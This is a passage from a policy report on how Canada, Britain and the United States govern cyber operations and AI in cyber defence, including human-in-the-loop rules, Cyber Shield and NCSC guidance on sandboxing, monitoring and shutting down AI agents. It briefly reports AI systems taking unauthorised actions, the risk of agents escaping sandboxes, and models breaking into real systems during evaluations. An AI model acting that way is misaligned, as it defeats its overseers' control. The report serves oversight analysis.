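The CSE Act provides for two types of operation on foreign systems. A defensive cyber operation helps protect federal systems, or others that the minister has designated as important. CSE describes it as a measure for major incidents when other steps are not enough. An active cyber operation can "degrade, disrupt, influence, respond to or interfere with" the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign people, states or groups, as long as these relate to international affairs, defence or security. Unlike a defensive operation, it does not have to protect a particular computer system.

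For both types, the chief of CSE first applies to the defence minister in writing. The application must set out facts that would allow the minister to conclude that the authorisation is necessary and meets the legal conditions.

The defence minister can authorise an active operation only if the foreign minister has requested it or consented to it. The consent may be oral at first, with written confirmation as soon as feasible. Before authorising a defensive operation, the defence minister only has to consult the foreign minister, who can object but cannot veto it. CSE calls this a "two-key" system, although only active operations need both ministers' agreement.

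The distinction between defensive and active operations matters because CSE may carry out the same activities in both. It may gain access to systems, install or delete things on them, disrupt them and do whatever is reasonably necessary to keep its work secret. If criminals rented a foreign server to attack Canadian hospitals, disabling it could be a defensive operation, because it would protect designated systems, or an active one, because it would disrupt a foreign criminal group. The technical steps and the risk of offending the host country could be identical, but the foreign minister could stop only the active operation.

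The defence minister must then have reasonable grounds to believe that the activities are reasonable and proportionate, and that CSE could not reasonably achieve the objective by other means. The minister must make this decision personally. The authorisation must specify the activities or "classes of activities" it permits, the people or classes of people who may carry them out, any conditions, and an expiry date no more than a year away. The minister can extend a cyber security authorisation for up to another year, but cannot extend one for foreign operations, so CSE must apply again to continue those.

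If an important fact in the application changes, the chief must tell the minister, who can amend or cancel the authorisation. The chief must also send the minister a written report on its results within 90 days after the authorisation expires.

There is no emergency procedure for authorising foreign operations. Its absence matters less here because the emergency procedure exists to avoid waiting for the Intelligence Commissioner, who has no part in approving these operations. Having to apply in writing could still cause delay in a crisis, but CSE can avoid this by getting authorisation in advance. The committee of parliamentarians found that CSE carried out no defensive operations under its first authorisation, which dates from September 2019.

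### What CSE may not do

CSE must not direct an operation at Canadians anywhere, at anyone in Canada, or at any internet infrastructure in Canada. It must not cause death or bodily harm, intentionally or through criminal negligence, or wilfully try to obstruct justice or democracy.

The territorial ban means CSE cannot use these powers for the fourth kind of action, changing someone else's system inside the country. If the accountancy firm with the hijacked server were Canadian, CSE could not break in to clean it under a cyber operations authorisation, even though the intruder was foreign. It could help the police do so, with the same powers and limits as the police, including any need for a warrant.

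When CSE helps the armed forces under the assistance part of its mandate, it acts under the military's legal authority and restrictions. The requirement for two ministers' approval therefore applies to CSE's own operations, but not necessarily to every Canadian military operation in which CSE takes part. The distinction is not obvious to outsiders, because members of the armed forces' cyber command also work within CSE's operations.

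The ban on bodily harm uses the Criminal Code's definition, which covers any injury that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is more than "transient or trifling". This is a low threshold for injury, but CSE breaks the ban only if it causes the harm intentionally or through criminal negligence. If CSE disabled a rented server and patients suffered because a foreign clinic turned out to depend on it, careful preparation would make intent or criminal negligence much harder to prove.

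People who follow an authorisation are also immune from criminal and civil liability for anything they reasonably do under it. The Act lets the minister authorise operations despite the laws of Canada and of any foreign state, so Canadian law allows CSE staff to do things that would be crimes in the country where the server is.

### Four authorisations for many operations

The Communications Security Establishment reported 13 ministerial authorisations for the year from April 2025 to March 2026:

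| Purpose | Number | Role of the foreign minister | Intelligence Commissioner's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security, federal institutions | 1 | none required | required |
| Cyber security, other institutions | 5 | none required | required |
| Foreign intelligence | 3 | none required | required |
| Active cyber operations | 3 | request or consent | not required |
| Defensive cyber operations | 1 | consultation | not required |

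All nine authorisations that required the commissioner's approval received it. There were four authorisations for foreign operations, the same number as the year before. Each had a specific objective but could support several operations.

CSE ran several operations that year under those four. It acted against ten of the most significant ransomware groups at once, making parts of their infrastructure unusable. In another case, it disabled the systems of a group behind more than 25 incidents in Canada and deleted a large amount of stolen data that was for sale. It also disrupted brokers of the chemicals used to make fentanyl and damaged the credibility of a foreign extremist group. After the cyber centre spotted a phishing campaign against federal institutions, CSE's intelligence staff identified the attackers' tools, and a defensive operation then disrupted the attackers' infrastructure.

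Ministers therefore approve classes of action, which makes it harder to say who answers for a particular mistake. How much the minister decides depends on how narrowly the authorisation defines the class. An authorisation for "disabling servers used only by these three groups" leaves CSE much less to decide than one for "disrupting foreign cybercrime", but the Act does not require classes to be narrow.

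CSE works with Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, to assess the diplomatic and legal risks of proposed operations. Officials outside CSE may therefore examine a plan in more detail than the ministers did when they signed the authorisation. But the Act requires only the ministers' involvement, so this further assessment depends on how the two organisations choose to work together.

The Act does not require a person to approve each command during an operation. An authorisation must specify who may carry out the activities, which implies that people are responsible for them, but those people could use software that acts by itself within the approved class of activities. A tool that disables every server on a prepared list would fit easily within such an authorisation, but an AI agent that chose new targets during the operation would be much harder to justify, because the minister must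 conclude beforehand that the activities are proportionate.

### Who checks CSE's work

CSE needs approval from the commissioner, an independent official, to read emails on a federal network but not to wipe a criminal's server abroad. This is probably because the commissioner's job centres on the collection of information, which can intrude on Canadians' privacy, while the main risks of a foreign operation are diplomatic. CSE also cannot use a foreign operations authorisation to gather information. It needs a separate foreign intelligence or cyber security authorisation, which the commissioner will have approved unless it was an emergency. The commissioner therefore has some control over the intelligence behind an operation, but none over the decision to carry it out.

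Independent review of that decision comes afterwards. The defence minister must send the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency the chief's report on each authorisation for foreign operations, and must tell the agency about any significant change in the facts. The agency first examined these powers in *CSE's governance of active and defensive cyber operations*, a top-secret report that it released in heavily redacted form. CJME reported that the agency found CSE needed to set out clearly how its operations complied with international law.

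The finding shows a weakness in the Act. Parliament can let CSE ignore another country's criminal law, but it cannot release Canada from its obligations to that country. A minister who knows only that an operation is legal in Canada does not know whether the host state could reasonably regard it as a violation of its sovereignty. CSE says in its two latest annual reports that its assessments with the foreign ministry take international law into account, and in its AI strategy it claims "a proven record of upholding international law and cyber norms". Outsiders can do little to check that claim because the operations are secret.

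In 2025–26 the review agency piloted a "technical assurance review" of CSE, using new methods to examine CSE's technical information and systems over a short period. Such reviews could become more important as CSE automates more of its work, because reviewers need to look at the software, as well as the minister's signed authorisation, to know whether the software stayed within the authorised limits.

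### What CSE promises about AI

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) made keeping a human in the loop a "key principle" of the AI strategy it published in 2024–25. CSE defines a human-in-the-loop AI system as one that "requires human interaction before effecting an outcome", which is close to the usual meaning. Under the strategy, humans must be accountable for the results and have "ultimate control over the outcomes".

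CSE applies the principle most clearly to translation. Its software translates intercepted messages so that analysts can search them, but linguists check a translation before anyone relies on it for a report or a decision. The malware tool, by contrast, quarantines a file before it is analysed, with no human in the loop by CSE's own definition.

Parts of the strategy could allow this. One passage requires a human expert to remain responsible, "wherever appropriate", for AI outputs that support decisions, and the glossary links the human in the loop to decisions with greater impact. Under these passages, CSE could let AI quarantine a file but require a person to approve anything more serious. But elsewhere CSE states without qualification that an expert "must validate" AI outputs that support decision-making. CSE could argue that quarantining a file does not support a decision, but then the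 requirement would not apply when AI acts directly, which is when a mistake takes effect fastest.

CSE's cyber centre gave similar advice to other organisations in March 2026, when it published ten security actions for those that use AI and recommended human oversight for "critical decisions". As with the Australian advice on high-impact actions, its effect depends largely on who decides what is critical.

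The federal rules on automated decisions probably add few limits on cyber defence. They are meant for administrative decisions about people and businesses, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Blocking a connection or disabling a foreign server is a different kind of decision. In its strategy, CSE promises to act consistently with the CSE Act and the "spirit" of government directives, which is a looser commitment than promising to follow each directive.

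The National Cyber Security Strategy of February 2025 focuses more on cooperation. Under it, CSE protects government systems, leads the technical response to incidents and advises other organisations. The government also set up the Canadian Cyber Defence Collective, in which CSE and selected companies share intelligence and develop technical measures against attacks. Its members began working together on operations and analysis in 2025. The collective could help CSE reach companies that have no sensor, although each company would still have to apply the shared measures itself.

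The most consequential use of AI may be in operations abroad. CSE's strategy includes "exploring" with the defence and foreign ministries how AI could support these operations. That could mean anything from summarising intelligence about a target to choosing the next step inside a foreign network. The strategy promises human control, but CSE can revise that policy without going to Parliament. The defence minister could make human control binding for a particular set of operations, because the Act allows the minister to attach any condition he or she considers advisable in the public interest. For example, the minister could require a person to approve each new target.

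## United Kingdom: plans for AI agents that find and fix weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants AI agents to search important networks for weaknesses, fix what they find and stop intruders, often without a person approving each step. This would be a much wider role than Canada gives its federal sensors, which act automatically only on triggers that staff have checked. The British project, Cyber Shield, is a proposal without a timetable. For now, the NCSC advises organisations to keep agents under tight control, and Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has argued that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do. British operations against computers abroad come under separate principles and need a minister's permission.

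### What Cyber Shield would do

Dan Jarvis, the security minister, outlined a national cyber shield in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said the intelligence agency had drawn up a blueprint. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published the outline on 7 July in a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. It is developing the project with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

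The NCSC's main reason for these plans is speed. Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, quotes its warning that AI has cut some attack tasks, such as looking for vulnerabilities, from weeks to minutes. The NCSC also expects that attackers will soon run whole intrusions without human help.

The plan relies on "red" and "blue" agents, named after security exercises in which a red team of specialists attacks a network and a blue team defends it. If the invented hospital supplier had taken part, a red agent might have discovered weeks earlier that the warehouse manager's password was enough to log in from anywhere. A blue agent could then have turned on a second login check. If the intruder had still got in, a blue agent could have isolated the laptop and warned the agents at other companies.

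Muncaster and Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* both list six functions that the NCSC considers necessary:

1. AI that is reliable and explainable enough to change live systems at scale;
2. agents that belong to different organisations but can identify, trust and communicate with one another;
3. automatic discovery and repair of weaknesses, on a scale that human teams could not manage;
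4. real-time sharing of information between organisations, to detect and contain intruders;
5. automatic scanning of the internet addresses of critical British systems for exposed weaknesses;
6. automatic protective measures at national scale, such as blocking known malicious domains.

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. Internet providers already load the NCSC's list of harmful sites into their filters, so some of the national blocking exists too. The NCSC acknowledges that some functions need "significant progress in research". Reliability must be one of them, since Chismon has described making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy as an unsolved problem. Trust between agents also looks hard, because an intruder who took over one trusted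 agent could send false warnings to all the others and get them to block something harmless.

The NCSC plans to start by finding weaknesses and move to automatic repair later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. It would test the agents with network defenders in government and critical sectors, then look for versions that companies could sell more widely.

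### Where people would remain in control

The owner of each system would decide beforehand what an agent may do to it. IT Pro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that owners would authorise the AI to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes". They would not need to see each change. Haigh imagines agents that may not need human intervention to deal with weaknesses, so staff would be on the loop at most, and sometimes out of it.

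The word "significant" goes further than the NCSC's current advice. The NCSC helped write the Australian guidance of May 2026 on AI in cyber defence, under which a person approves high-impact changes and AI acts alone only in narrow ways that staff can reverse. The guidance and Cyber Shield do not strictly contradict each other, because the guidance is for organisations using current tools and Cyber Shield is a goal. But the NCSC has not yet explained what evidence would justify moving from the guidance's limits to that goal.

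Who would be in charge when agents act together across many organisations is also unclear. Muncaster and IT Pro describe agents that run national-level operations under the control of individual organisations. Computer Weekly describes agents that could act on behalf of the UK or under an organisation's authority, within limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators. Suppose the NCSC wants every electricity company to cut off a remote-access tool immediately, but one company needs the tool to restart a power station. That company can refuse if the companies are in control, but if a regulator has set the limits, the agent may cut off the tool anyway.

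An owner's permission also matters legally, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. Consent from the hospital supplier would therefore not entitle anyone to send a red agent into a hospital's network. Forbidding the agent to enter may not keep it out. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed login details. A red agent could enter a hospital's network in the same way if it found a hospital password saved on the supplier's server.

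### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained the difficulty in the centre's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. The politics is mostly the ordinary kind inside organisations, about who may change what and who gets the blame.

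An attacker has to work out, for example, whether there is an exploit for a particular vulnerability and how to avoid detection. Each attempt quickly gives a clear result, such as whether the exploit worked or whether the malware contacted its controller. Automated tools do well with results like these because they can try something, see whether it worked and try again. A failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm.

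Defenders often have no such result to judge by. If nothing happens after the hospital supplier blocks an address, the block may have stopped the intruder, or the intruder may have switched to another address. Defenders also work on live systems, so a mistake can disrupt what they are trying to protect. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to work remotely, and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defensive action that takes down the company's IT. Because mistakes can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure, a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

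Chismon concludes that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up, and calls this "an inconvenient truth". *Tipping the Scales* (2025) similarly argues that failures of unreliable AI are less of a problem for attackers than for defenders, especially when the attackers do not mind collateral damage.

The argument is convincing for changes to live systems but weaker for finding vulnerabilities, where defenders can get the same clear results as attackers. *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the NCSC's examples of offensive techniques that defenders already use in this way, which are vulnerability research and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Staff usually test an application before it goes live and report any flaws to its developers, so the testing poses little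 risk to the business. The red half of Cyber Shield should therefore be much easier to build than the blue half.

Red agents could also supply some of the feedback that blue agents lack, by repeating an attack after a blue agent changes a setting to see whether it still works. A failed attack would show that the hole is closed, but not that the supplier can still send dialysis filters to forty hospitals. The supplier could check some of this automatically too, for instance by placing a dummy order after every change. Organisations with good tests of their own services would have less need for a person to watch each repair. Many lack such tests, and writing them is slow work that a national programme cannot easily do for them.

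### Chismon's test for automating an action

Chismon advises defenders to design around these constraints instead of imitating attackers and risking breakages. They should begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. To judge the risk of automating anything more, they should consider its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

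One or two of these factors would not be enough, as the hospital supplier's two machines show. Isolating the manager's laptop and isolating the ordering server are similar in direct reach and reversibility and differ only in impact and criticality. A national block on a malicious domain is predictable and quick to lift, but its reach is very wide.

These factors are more useful than the Australian rule about "high impact" actions because they give an organisation particular things to look for. They do not settle how much risk is too much, or what to do when they conflict. They also suit fixed rules better than agents. An agent will usually do worst on predictability, and a head of security would have to assess everything its permissions allow, including combinations of steps that look harmless separately.

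Chismon does not think organisations can rely on agentic defence yet, and warns them to keep improving their security in "the traditional way" rather than wait for it. He promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence as part of the Cyber Shield work. In October the NCSC (2026) announced a chapter on AI in its research problem book, a collection of open questions for researchers.

### Matching controls to an agent's freedom

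The NCSC's practical advice on agents is not law, and most of it applies to all agents, not only those used in cyber defence. In May 2026 the NCSC, the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, quotes the agencies as saying that, until standards improve, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The NCSC's own summary also warns that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

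The NCSC followed this with more detailed interim advice, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. Its central recommendation, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is that an organisation should decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk it will accept before choosing the controls. An agent that only makes suggestions needs fewer controls than one that changes live systems with little human involvement.

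The organisation should write down what the agent may do, when it must stop and ask for approval, and which "red lines" it must never cross. Instructions alone are not enough, because an agent may interpret them too literally or, on a long task, lose track of them when the software compresses its record of earlier steps. The NCSC suggests repeating the critical instructions and backing them up with technical limits. It also warns against relying only on the safeguards that AI companies build into their models. For higher risks, it mentions classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content or actions, and "deterministic provers", which apply logical checks that do not vary from one run to the next.

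The amount of human involvement should depend on the harm an agent could do. The NCSC uses the usual three categories of in, on and out of the loop. For higher-risk uses, it recommends human oversight alongside technical controls, with real-time monitoring and named people or groups responsible for the agent's activity. An organisation can also let an agent work by itself within agreed limits but keep a human in the loop for communications outside them. A proxy, which is a server that relays the agent's traffic, can hold each of those requests until a person approves it. Such a proxy would have stopped the supplier's agent from logging in to a hospital's stock system, even if the agent had the password.

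The NCSC says every agent should run in a sandbox. It grades network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running on the organisation's own machines. The NCSC uses a similar scale for separating the agent from other software, ending with dedicated hardware. Because an agent might find a flaw in its sandbox and escape, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks. It also says each agent should have its own identity, the fewest permissions that will do the job and login credentials that expire as soon as is practical.

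Some of this is awkward for defence, because a blue agent has to reach the machines it protects, and to contain an intruder it needs powers that would cause concern in an agent that books travel. Disconnecting it from the internet would prevent it from exchanging warnings with agents elsewhere, which is one of Cyber Shield's six functions.

The advice on working hours creates a similar problem. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is a sensible way to test an agent, but the hospital supplier's intruder arrived at 2:10 on a Saturday morning, when automatic containment was most valuable because hardly anyone was at work. Until the trial ended, the supplier would have had to rely on its older, simpler rules at such times.

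The NCSC also insists that staff must always be able to "pull the plug" at once. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, so they should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the AI model. Halting a defensive agent during an intrusion removes a defence, so the supplier would need a fallback, such as the fixed rule that isolates infected machines. It would also need to know what the agent had already changed. The NCSC recommends detailed records of the agent's actions, ideally in a form that nobody can alter, and these would help staff to undo a half-finished repair.

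The NCSC also encourages organisations to make autonomous activity easy for outsiders to trace, for instance by using internet addresses that reveal their owner and adding identifying details to outgoing messages. A company that noticed a red agent probing its server could then contact the people responsible instead of treating the probe as an attack. Criminals could copy the identifying details, so the company would still have to check them.

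### Work with the AI Security Institute

The NCSC has been more optimistic in its work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute has found that AI agents are making rapid progress in realistic attack scenarios. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with the NCSC about the benefits for defenders. The two bodies think AI could speed up defensive work by helping to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate threats, and automate mitigation and response.

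The two organisations describe foundations that could help defenders keep an advantage as AI improves. This is hard to reconcile with Chismon's expectation that defence will struggle to keep up, though the disagreement may be mostly about when defenders use AI. Strengthening a system before an attack gives staff time to test each change, and an investigator can check what AI has found before acting on it. The problems Chismon describes are worst in automated response, where the AI changes a live system during an attack. The NCSC could therefore be right about AI's value to defenders in general and still need a person to make the decisions where speed matters most.

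### Specialists' doubts about Cyber Shield

Specialists who spoke to Computer Weekly and IT Pro mostly welcomed the project but doubted that organisations were ready for it. Those quoted here all work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in what the government builds and buys. Their objections are still specific enough to judge on their merits.

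Michael Adjej of Illumio pointed out that many organisations essential to the country still run old systems and are slow to install patches, so their defences will not work at machine speed. Old equipment also makes mistakes more likely, because a repair that is routine on a modern server may crash one that its manufacturer no longer supports. Adjej also questioned whether public bodies could afford AI on this scale, and warned that without better data and control over identities, Cyber Shield might make existing weaknesses worse.

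Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would fix the weaknesses that a national scanner found, or whether they would "disappear into the abyss". The question is serious because the NCSC has decided to start with discovery, and it has already warned of a "patch wave", in which researchers and AI tools reveal flaws faster than most organisations can fix them. If red agents arrive years before reliable blue ones, the number of unrepaired flaws will grow, and somebody will have to guard the affected systems. Marriott said the project would be a significant step forward if it were part of a considered strategy, but not if it turned out to be "ungoverned AI" without clear oversight.

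Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argued that most victims are breached through ordinary failures, such as weak passwords and poor monitoring, and that an AI agent would miss many of these because they are problems of process or configuration. He is probably right about the causes but too pessimistic about the agents. The AI models that got into real systems in the summer of 2026 often did so by reusing exposed credentials, so agents can find weaknesses of this kind. Fixing them is harder, because someone has to make several thousand employees use a second login check and deal with their complaints. This is what Chismon means by a political problem.

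Pete Luban of AttackIQ says the biggest challenge is getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence that the others trust and can act on. He does not think they can put off the work until AI-driven attacks mature.

Haigh had conceded much of this in the July post. He wrote that Cyber Shield "faces significant delivery challenges" and that neither the NCSC nor the government could develop and run it alone, and he invited companies, researchers and infrastructure operators to help. Chismon largely agreed with the doubts about readiness in the September post. Neither official has given a budget or a date by which blue agents should work. The *Cyber Shield* (2026) page in the NCSC's 2026 annual review still describes the project as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response".

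### Principles for operations abroad

The National Cyber Force carries out British operations against systems abroad. It combines staff from GCHQ and the armed forces, so GCHQ is involved in both these operations and Cyber Shield. In its 2023 guide, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, the force set out the principles that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountable operations comply with British and international law and are open to oversight. Precise ones affect the intended target at the intended time. To calibrate an operation, the force has to assess its likely impact, including the risk that the other side will escalate.

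The principles are official policy, but the legal permission comes from section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a secretary of state authorise GCHQ to do things abroad for which its staff would otherwise be liable under British law. The minister must be satisfied that staff will do only what is necessary and that the likely consequences are reasonable. In an urgent case a senior official can sign the authorisation, but only if the minister has expressly approved it. An authorisation lasts six months, half the Canadian maximum, unless the minister renews it. As in Canada, it can cover a whole class of acts.

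People therefore have to make at least two judgements before an operation begins. A minister decides whether the consequences would be reasonable, and the force's planners decide whether they understand the target well enough to limit the effect to it. As under the Canadian Act, software could carry out the commands, but an AI agent that chose new targets during the operation would be hard to reconcile with either judgement.

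The force's work is also an exception to the maxim that offensive problems are technical. A criminal can ignore collateral damage, but the force, like a defender, needs permission, must avoid breaking the wrong thing and has to answer for mistakes. Its results can be equally hard to measure, because an agent gets no automatic signal of whether, for example, criminals have stopped trusting one another. The guide describes operations that aim to change what opponents believe and how they behave, for instance by making them distrust their own systems. A commentary from RUSI, the London defence think tank, illustrates this approach with Operation Cronos, in which the National Crime Agency disrupted the ransomware group LockBit and eroded trust among its members.

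The same commentary notes a lack of publicly acknowledged operations by the force, so it uses a police example instead. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the force's published principles with what it does. Another RUSI commentary calls the guide a landmark and urges the government not to retreat into secrecy. It adds that the force itself regards greater transparency as a continuing challenge. Until the force discusses at least some operations publicly, nobody outside government and its oversight bodies can tell how much people decide in each operation and how much they leave to software.

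## United States: AI in network defence and delegated authority for operations

In Canada and Britain, ministers authorise operations against computers abroad, but the American military has been able to start such operations without White House approval since 2018. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which private companies would carry out such operations under federal control. His administration also wants AI agents that can disrupt foreign attackers on their own. Most of the policies on who must approve which operations are presidential memoranda and departmental directives. A president can change these without Congress, and some are secret.

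### What the 2026 strategy promises

The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on 6 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) lists its six priorities: shaping adversaries' behaviour, streamlining regulation, modernising federal networks, securing critical infrastructure, promoting technology and AI, and training more cyber workers. To shape adversaries' behaviour, the government commits to using its full range of defensive and offensive operations, according to law.co.il's *Trump Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy and AI Policy* (2026).

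The promises about AI come under the fifth priority. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises them as securing everything AI depends on, from data centres to models, and prioritising AI agents and other tools that autonomously detect and disrupt foreign threats.

"Disrupt" is broad enough here to cover both an agent that cuts the warehouse manager's laptop off from the intruder's server and one that breaks into the server abroad and wipes it. As Mayer Brown summarises it, the commitment has no condition about human approval in either case. This is less alarming because a strategy sets priorities and gives nobody the legal power to break into a computer. Someone who has that power must still decide to use it, and other rules determine who that is.

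President Biden's strategy of March 2023 appeared before AI agents could do this kind of work, so comparing it with the 2026 strategy shows little about how policy on human approval has changed. Both strategies call for disrupting attackers, but they differ more clearly on the role of companies. The Biden administration mainly wanted companies to share intelligence and coordinate with federal agencies, whereas the 2026 strategy promises to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks" (quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss).

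The administration presents its cyber strategy as a break with the past, promising that, unlike other American administrations, it "will not tinker at the edges" (Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026)). But the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. This weakens both the administration's claim and the complaint that the strategy is unusually aggressive. However, two strategies can both include a pillar on disrupting attackers and still differ on who should do it.

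The consultancy Forrester criticised the strategy for giving little guidance on how to carry out its initiatives. At five pages of text, it is the shortest American cybersecurity strategy in a decade, according to Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America*. Forrester adds that recent executive orders and longer documents from Trump's first term fill some of the gaps. The criticism is fair on automation, because a federal head of security cannot learn from a promise to deploy agents whether an agent may isolate a server without human approval.

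### AI in civilian agencies' security centres

Civilian agencies rely on more general rules. A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI and, where practicable, a fail-safe. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, co-wrote the May 2026 guidance that tells organisations to give AI agents only low-risk tasks.

An agency can follow both documents by letting an AI agent propose a fix and leaving the decision to a person. Suppose the stolen password belonged to a clerk in a federal department. An agent in the department's security centre would read the alert, collect the relevant logs and draft a command to isolate the clerk's laptop, listing the evidence for it and its likely side effects. An analyst would accept, change or reject the proposal, and a separate program would carry out any approved command. This saves a good deal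 of time, because investigating an alert usually takes longer than issuing the command. It is also safer than giving the agent control of the network, since an intruder who planted misleading text in the logs could at worst cause the agent to make a bad proposal.

Analysts see the case as the agent presents it and may miss whatever the agent's summary leaves out. They therefore need an independent source of information, such as a list of machines the department cannot do without.

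The design also needs staff on duty to review the software's proposals. EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, pointed out that the administration had no detailed plan for how CISA would meet its responsibilities with its limited capacity (EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*). An understaffed security centre can leave proposals waiting or let the software act alone, and the strategy's strong support for autonomous tools makes the second choice easier to defend.

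### Who can start a military operation

In 2018, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It gave the Department of Defense and its Cyber Command authority to start cyber operations without prior White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The memorandum is classified, so the public does not know exactly which operations it covers, what conditions apply or how far down the chain of command the authority goes.

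Delegation of this kind removes steps from the approval process, but people still make the decision. Suppose Cyber Command wants to disable the rented server behind the attack on the hospital supplier. If the White House has to approve, diplomats can object that the host country will be offended, or an intelligence agency that it is secretly monitoring the same server. A commander with delegated authority can act sooner. The commander probably understands the target better than the president's staff do, but may know less about what other departments stand to lose.

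Delegating authority for an operation is different from automating it. A president could personally approve an operation that software then carries out without supervision, and a junior commander with delegated authority could insist on approving every command. Delegation saves time before an operation starts, while automation saves time during it. An official who complains that approval is too slow may want either, and a government that agrees to one has not necessarily agreed to the other.

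The current terms of NSPM-13 are unclear. The Biden administration began a review of it across several departments. Shortly before the 2026 strategy came out, the journalist David DiMolfetta reported that the second Trump administration also planned to re-examine it, along with PPD-41, the directive on responding to major cyber incidents (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*). Because NSPM-13 is secret, a president can rewrite it without outsiders learning what changed.

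### A rule on human judgement that leaves out cyberspace

The Department of Defense has a published policy on machines that choose their own targets, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force.

Many people, including some officers, take this to mean that a human must approve each attack. In 2021 an army colonel working on defences against drones said that department policy required a person "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. He was wrong, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The directive allows the military to build autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without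 further human involvement once somebody has activated them.

Human control comes mostly from decisions made beforehand. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces can use it. They must repeat the process if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography (Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*).

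Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack, provided they target equipment and an operator supervises them. A similar argument supports automatic containment in a computer network, where the attack may also be too fast for a person to approve each response, and the defender acts only locally while a person supervises and can intervene.

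However, the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that isolates an infected army laptop would probably fall outside it even without the cyber exemption. The exemption therefore matters mainly for tools that attack.

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, gave the official reason for keeping cyber systems exempt from the autonomous weapons directive. He believed that the 2012 version had already left them out. Other policies governed them, and the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement. His account does not explain why the department first exempted cyber systems.

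There are reasonable arguments for it. A geographic limit is hard to apply to malware that travels through hijacked computers in several countries. Operators also constantly adapt their tools as a target's defences change, and requiring new senior approval after each substantial change could make the tools useless.

But Horowitz's reliance on other policies is hard to accept without seeing them, and NSPM-13 is classified. Cyber weapons can also do physical damage, for instance by interfering with the control systems of a factory or power station. A missile that picks its own targets has to meet published standards for testing, time limits and senior approval, but the public cannot tell whether malware that picks its own targets faces equally strict rules. The department's 2020 AI principles cover its AI more generally and call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended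 ways. This means a human must be able to intervene, which is a weaker requirement than human approval.

Critics of the directive have concentrated on physical weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If so, applying that phrase to cyberspace would change little by itself, and extending the directive's testing and senior reviews to cyberspace would do more.

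### The order to rewrite the directive

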